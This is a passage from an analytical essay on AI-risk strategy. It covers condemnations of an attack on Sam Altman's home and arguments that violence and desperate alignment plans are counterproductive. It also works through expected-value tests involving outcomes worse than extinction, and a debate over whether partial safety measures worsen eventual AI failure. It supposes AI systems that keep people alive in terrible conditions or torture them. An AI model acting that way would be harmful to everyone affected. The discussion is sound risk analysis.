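Organisations concerned about AI risk condemned the attack on Altman's home. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), published the same day, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment. It said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years but had never had a role in the organisation. Its moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message,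 and they banned him after the attack. Stop AI said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

Critics think condemning violence afterwards isn't enough. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing groups that want regulation with groups that want to destroy technology. PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them desperate people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. Each of these claims is plausible, but we can't tell from a few incidents whether such groups prevent more violence than they inspire, especially when one suspect may have been seriously ill.

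The size of the audience matters too. If 100,000 people believe that AI will probably kill everyone, and each has only a one in 100,000 chance of turning violent in a given year, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will that year. A movement can't eliminate that risk, but what it tolerates can affect the odds. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz asks people to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", but he thinks they should still be free to say how likely they believe extinction is.

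Some people online argued that anyone who truly expected AI to kill everyone would support violence, so those who condemn it must be insincere. Mowshowitz replied that violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that nothing does more damage to the cause. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." His point follows from the test for long-shot plans. Doubling the value of survival doubles both what a plan might gain and what it might destroy, so a plan that does more harm than good at low stakes still does so at high ones. After one attack, many companies and governments would still be developing AI, and they would have more reason to distrust the people who want them to stop.

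### Outcomes worse than extinction

The case for desperate plans assumes that nothing is worse for humanity than extinction. If that is wrong, a desperate plan could make things worse even in a doomed world. An AI might keep people alive in terrible conditions, or a dictatorship might use AI to make itself permanent. Researchers call the risk of suffering on an enormous scale "s-risk".

To include this in the test, let survival be worth 1 and extinction 0, and let the worse outcome be worth −L. Let k be the chance that a plan turns a world heading for extinction into one that suffers the worse outcome. The plan is then worth trying only if:

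(1 − p)g − ph > (1 − p)kL

With a 5 percent baseline, a rescue chance of 0.5 percent and a ruin chance of 5 percent, the left side is about 0.2 percentage points. If the worse outcome is as bad as survival is good, a k of about 0.24 percent cancels the benefit. If it is ten times as bad, a k of about 1 in 4,200 is enough to cancel it.

Nobody can estimate k that precisely, but there is some reason to think desperate alignment plans would raise it. An AI indifferent to people has little reason to keep them alive. One that developers hurriedly trained to care about people might keep them alive but get something essential wrong, such as what makes a life worth living. People who expect to die without such a plan may also pay little attention to this danger, particularly if they have only days to choose.

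A sensible precaution would be to study the desperate options in advance and identify those that could fail in this way. Some people would still accept a small risk of a terrible future for a chance of a good one, and others wouldn't at any odds. Better forecasts wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

### Whether partial safety can make failure worse

A plan might also do harm by succeeding for a while. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI development to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. It will improve her grip and help her climb higher, but it won't stop her from falling eventually. Refusing would be kinder, because she might break a few bones if she falls now but could die falling from higher up.

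Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A serious safety failure will happen at some point. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
- Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

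If all four are true, safety measures do more harm than good. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is very hard to believe.

An example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose AI has the same chance of failing each year until it first fails, and the damage grows with the square of the number of years, so a failure in the third year does 9 units. There are two possible futures. In one, AI keeps getting more powerful until it fails. In the other, researchers end the danger after five years by learning to make AI safe.

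| Chance of failure each year | Expected damage if the danger never ends | Expected damage if the danger ends after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 28 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 190 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 780 | 2.4 |

If failure is certain eventually, every improvement in safety increases the expected damage. If the danger ends after five years, cutting the annual chance of failure from 50 to 25 percent still increases the expected damage, but cutting it to 5 percent makes the expected damage much lower.

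The most direct reply is that failure isn't certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. Safety depends on fallible people and institutions, which can only be made so reliable. Near-perfect safety also takes precise control, which destruction doesn't require. And even if AI strengthens both safety and the capacity for harm, the capacity for harm will sometimes get ahead by chance. These are good reasons to expect safety to be difficult, but they don't show that failure is certain. The danger could also end if people stop developing more powerful AI.

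A second reply is that looking only at the first failure is a mistake. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town, but we will still have saved 2,000 lives. They accept this reasoning when the later attacks are certain anyway. But with AI, an early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one, and safety measures might attract investment that makes the final catastrophe come sooner.

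Others would focus on limiting the damage when AI fails, as a net would limit the harm if the climber fell. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, and impossible when people have died. But they accept that some measures could make a failure less likely and less severe, as handles fixed to the rock could for a fall.

The argument also works only if there is no limit to how bad a failure can get. If a fall from either height would kill the climber, chalk does her no harm and gives her a little more time. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that the damage from AI may have no maximum, because AI could torture people instead of killing them. If nothing is worse than extinction, the argument stops applying once a failure would kill everyone.

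This argument is most convincing as a warning about safety methods that work well on today's systems, encourage developers to build stronger ones, and then stop working. It is much weaker as an argument against a halt, which limits the harm a failure could do by keeping systems less powerful. But if a halt collapsed and a faster race followed, the outcome could be worse than if nobody had stopped.
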